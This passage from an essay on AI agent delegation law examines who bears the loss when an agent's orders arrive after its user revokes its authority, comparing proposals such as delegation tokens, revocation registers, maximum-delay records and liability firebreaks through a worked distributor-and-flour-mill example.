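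Software removes one reason for that caution, because a supplier no longer has to guess where to look for a revocation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "delegation token", signed by the user, that gives either an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a stricter protocol. Each time someone relies on an agent's authority, the system checks how fresh its status information is and reserves part of the agent's spending limit, then issues a single-use credential, so the order at 10:01:50 would need its own.

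South and colleagues expect verification like this to reduce the need for apparent authority. They compare it to the security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Act, if one party skips an agreed procedure, the other may be able to avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. By analogy, a distributor that had cancelled its token could disown an order its agent placed with a supplier that had agreed to check the token but didn't. The analogy is imperfect because an order from a revoked agent arrives exactly as sent and contains no error in the usual sense. The rule would also apply only to suppliers that had agreed to check, whereas a register would bind suppliers even without their agreement. South and colleagues don't propose a rule on who bears a loss after revocation.

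Small traders would suffer most if recording a revocation in a register counted as notice to everyone. Suppose a village mill takes a dozen orders a month by email, and connecting to the register would cost it $1,200 a year. If the mill loses $60 on each unwanted order, the connection would have to prevent 20 of them a year to pay for itself. The mill would more likely refuse orders from AI agents and leave those customers to larger competitors.

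A register could also reveal a lot about the businesses and people in it. A public entry showing that the distributor withdrew its agent's purchasing authority at 10:00:00 might alarm its lenders. The queries are revealing too. South and colleagues warn that an identity service that handles every check could track an agent across businesses, and they suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each one. Chan and colleagues add that leaked activity records could help attackers find valuable targets.

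One remedy is to publish only random token numbers, which mean nothing to anyone who hasn't received the token. Suppliers could download the whole list and search it themselves, so nobody would learn which tokens they were checking. But a downloaded list, like a stored reply from the issuer, goes out of date.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The law could treat a supplier as knowing a token's status only if the token included an address for checking it, checking was free, and the supplier's system already accepted orders automatically. This rule would cover a national flour mill but not the village mill, which a court would judge by what it knew or had reason to suspect.

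### What the current proposals provide

Designers have made more progress on how quickly a revocation should reach an agent than on who bears the loss when it is late. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture for systems of AI agents, Sharma and Shah (2026) accept that a revocation may not reach a disconnected task at once, so they propose that each record of delegated authority state the longest delay its users will tolerate. They would make high-risk permissions short-lived and subject to an online check, but would let a low-risk, frequently repeated task run on a stored approval for a limited time.

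A stated maximum delay would be useful in a dispute, because a court could compare it with the log instead of deciding what queue is reasonable. But Sharma and Shah don't specify who pays when a revocation takes longer than the maximum. Their sample record contains an expiry time and a channel for revocations but no figure for the delay. The record is valid for five minutes, long enough for the distributor's agent to place 25 orders. They list consistent revocation across organisations as an open research problem.

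*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, comes closer to allocating losses. It says the system should immediately invalidate active tokens all the way down the chain of delegation if an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. For long chains, it proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. At a firebreak, the distributor's provider would have to either accept the loss on the sub-agent's 30 orders or get the owner's approval before appointing the sub-agent.

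The framework also protects the party doing the work. Users could withdraw consent at any time, but "subject to agreement terms or exit penalties", and contracts should provide compensation for cancelled tasks. This compensation covers the provider's wasted effort but not the cost of the flour. Tomašev and colleagues give no specific rule for purchases made after the user withdraws consent and before the tokens stop working.

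Chan and colleagues would let auditors and others issue certificates about an AI agent, for example about how much autonomy its user has authorised, and revoke them later. They leave open the conditions for revoking one. When they discuss rollbacks, they consider who would bear the cost of oversight failures, but they don't set a rule for the gap.

Law reformers have started from liability instead. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover the design of digital assistants, the contracts for supplying them, and suppliers' liability to third parties. They apply only to consumer contracts, so they would not cover the distributor. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the project's reporters, lists a broader set of twelve principles for automated decisions, including "Allocation of risks to the operator". From that heading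 alone, the operator could be the distributor, which put the AI agent to work, or the provider, which runs it.

A follow-on project, the European Law Institute's *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, also covers business deals and runs until March 2027. Its drafters could adopt Sharma and Shah's maximum delay and add what it lacks, a clause naming who pays when a stop message takes longer.

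### Half-finished work

A rule that punishes every second of delay would encourage providers to stop their agents partway through a task. Suppose the AI agent buys flour in one step and books a lorry in the next. If it stops between the two, the distributor owes $400 for flour that nobody will collect, and the mill may charge for storage. Either booking the lorry or cancelling the flour would be better than doing nothing.

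Few systems can undo their own actions. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. That count includes systems that can only restore a stored fact, which is much easier than reversing a payment. Chan and colleagues list how to interrupt an agent gracefully as a research question. Sharma and Shah require a revocation to stop new work and to define what happens to operations already in progress.

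Tomašev and colleagues propose that a system's response to a failure should depend on whether the task is reversible. Another agent can automatically take over a reversible task, but the system must stop at once or call a human if the task is irreversible and critical. Stopping at once is right before an irreversible step, but it can be wrong between two such steps, for example when an agent has sold the old delivery van but not yet paid for the new one.

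These difficulties justify a power to finish or undo what the agent has already begun, within limits on time and money. That power wouldn't cover the distributor's ten orders. The "batch" was only the provider's way of organising the work, and the agent could have stopped after any of the $400 purchases without leaving anything half done.

### Dividing the bill

The best default between the distributor and its provider is to make the provider bear losses once the revocation message has arrived and the agent has had a short time, say 15 seconds, to verify it and stop safely. The distributor would bear $120 for the first two orders and the provider $480 for the other eight. If the agent never read the message, the provider's share would rise to $4,380. The provider should normally cover the sub-agent's $1,800 too, unless the distributor set up the sub-agent itself. A $2,400 cap on liability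 would undo much of the rule's effect, because the provider would have little reason to prevent losses above it.

On the original facts, suppliers would keep their contracts. If the owner had cancelled the token at 10:00:00, a supplier with an automated system and a free status check might get a minute to notice. The first five orders would then bind the distributor, which could recover its loss on three of them from the provider. Suppliers that never checked would bear the loss on the remaining 70.

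Under that result, a provider whose agent never read its messages would pay only $180, which is too little. Suppliers should be able to recover part of their loss from the provider, but a court would struggle to decide how much, since a check by either the suppliers or the provider would have stopped all 70 orders.
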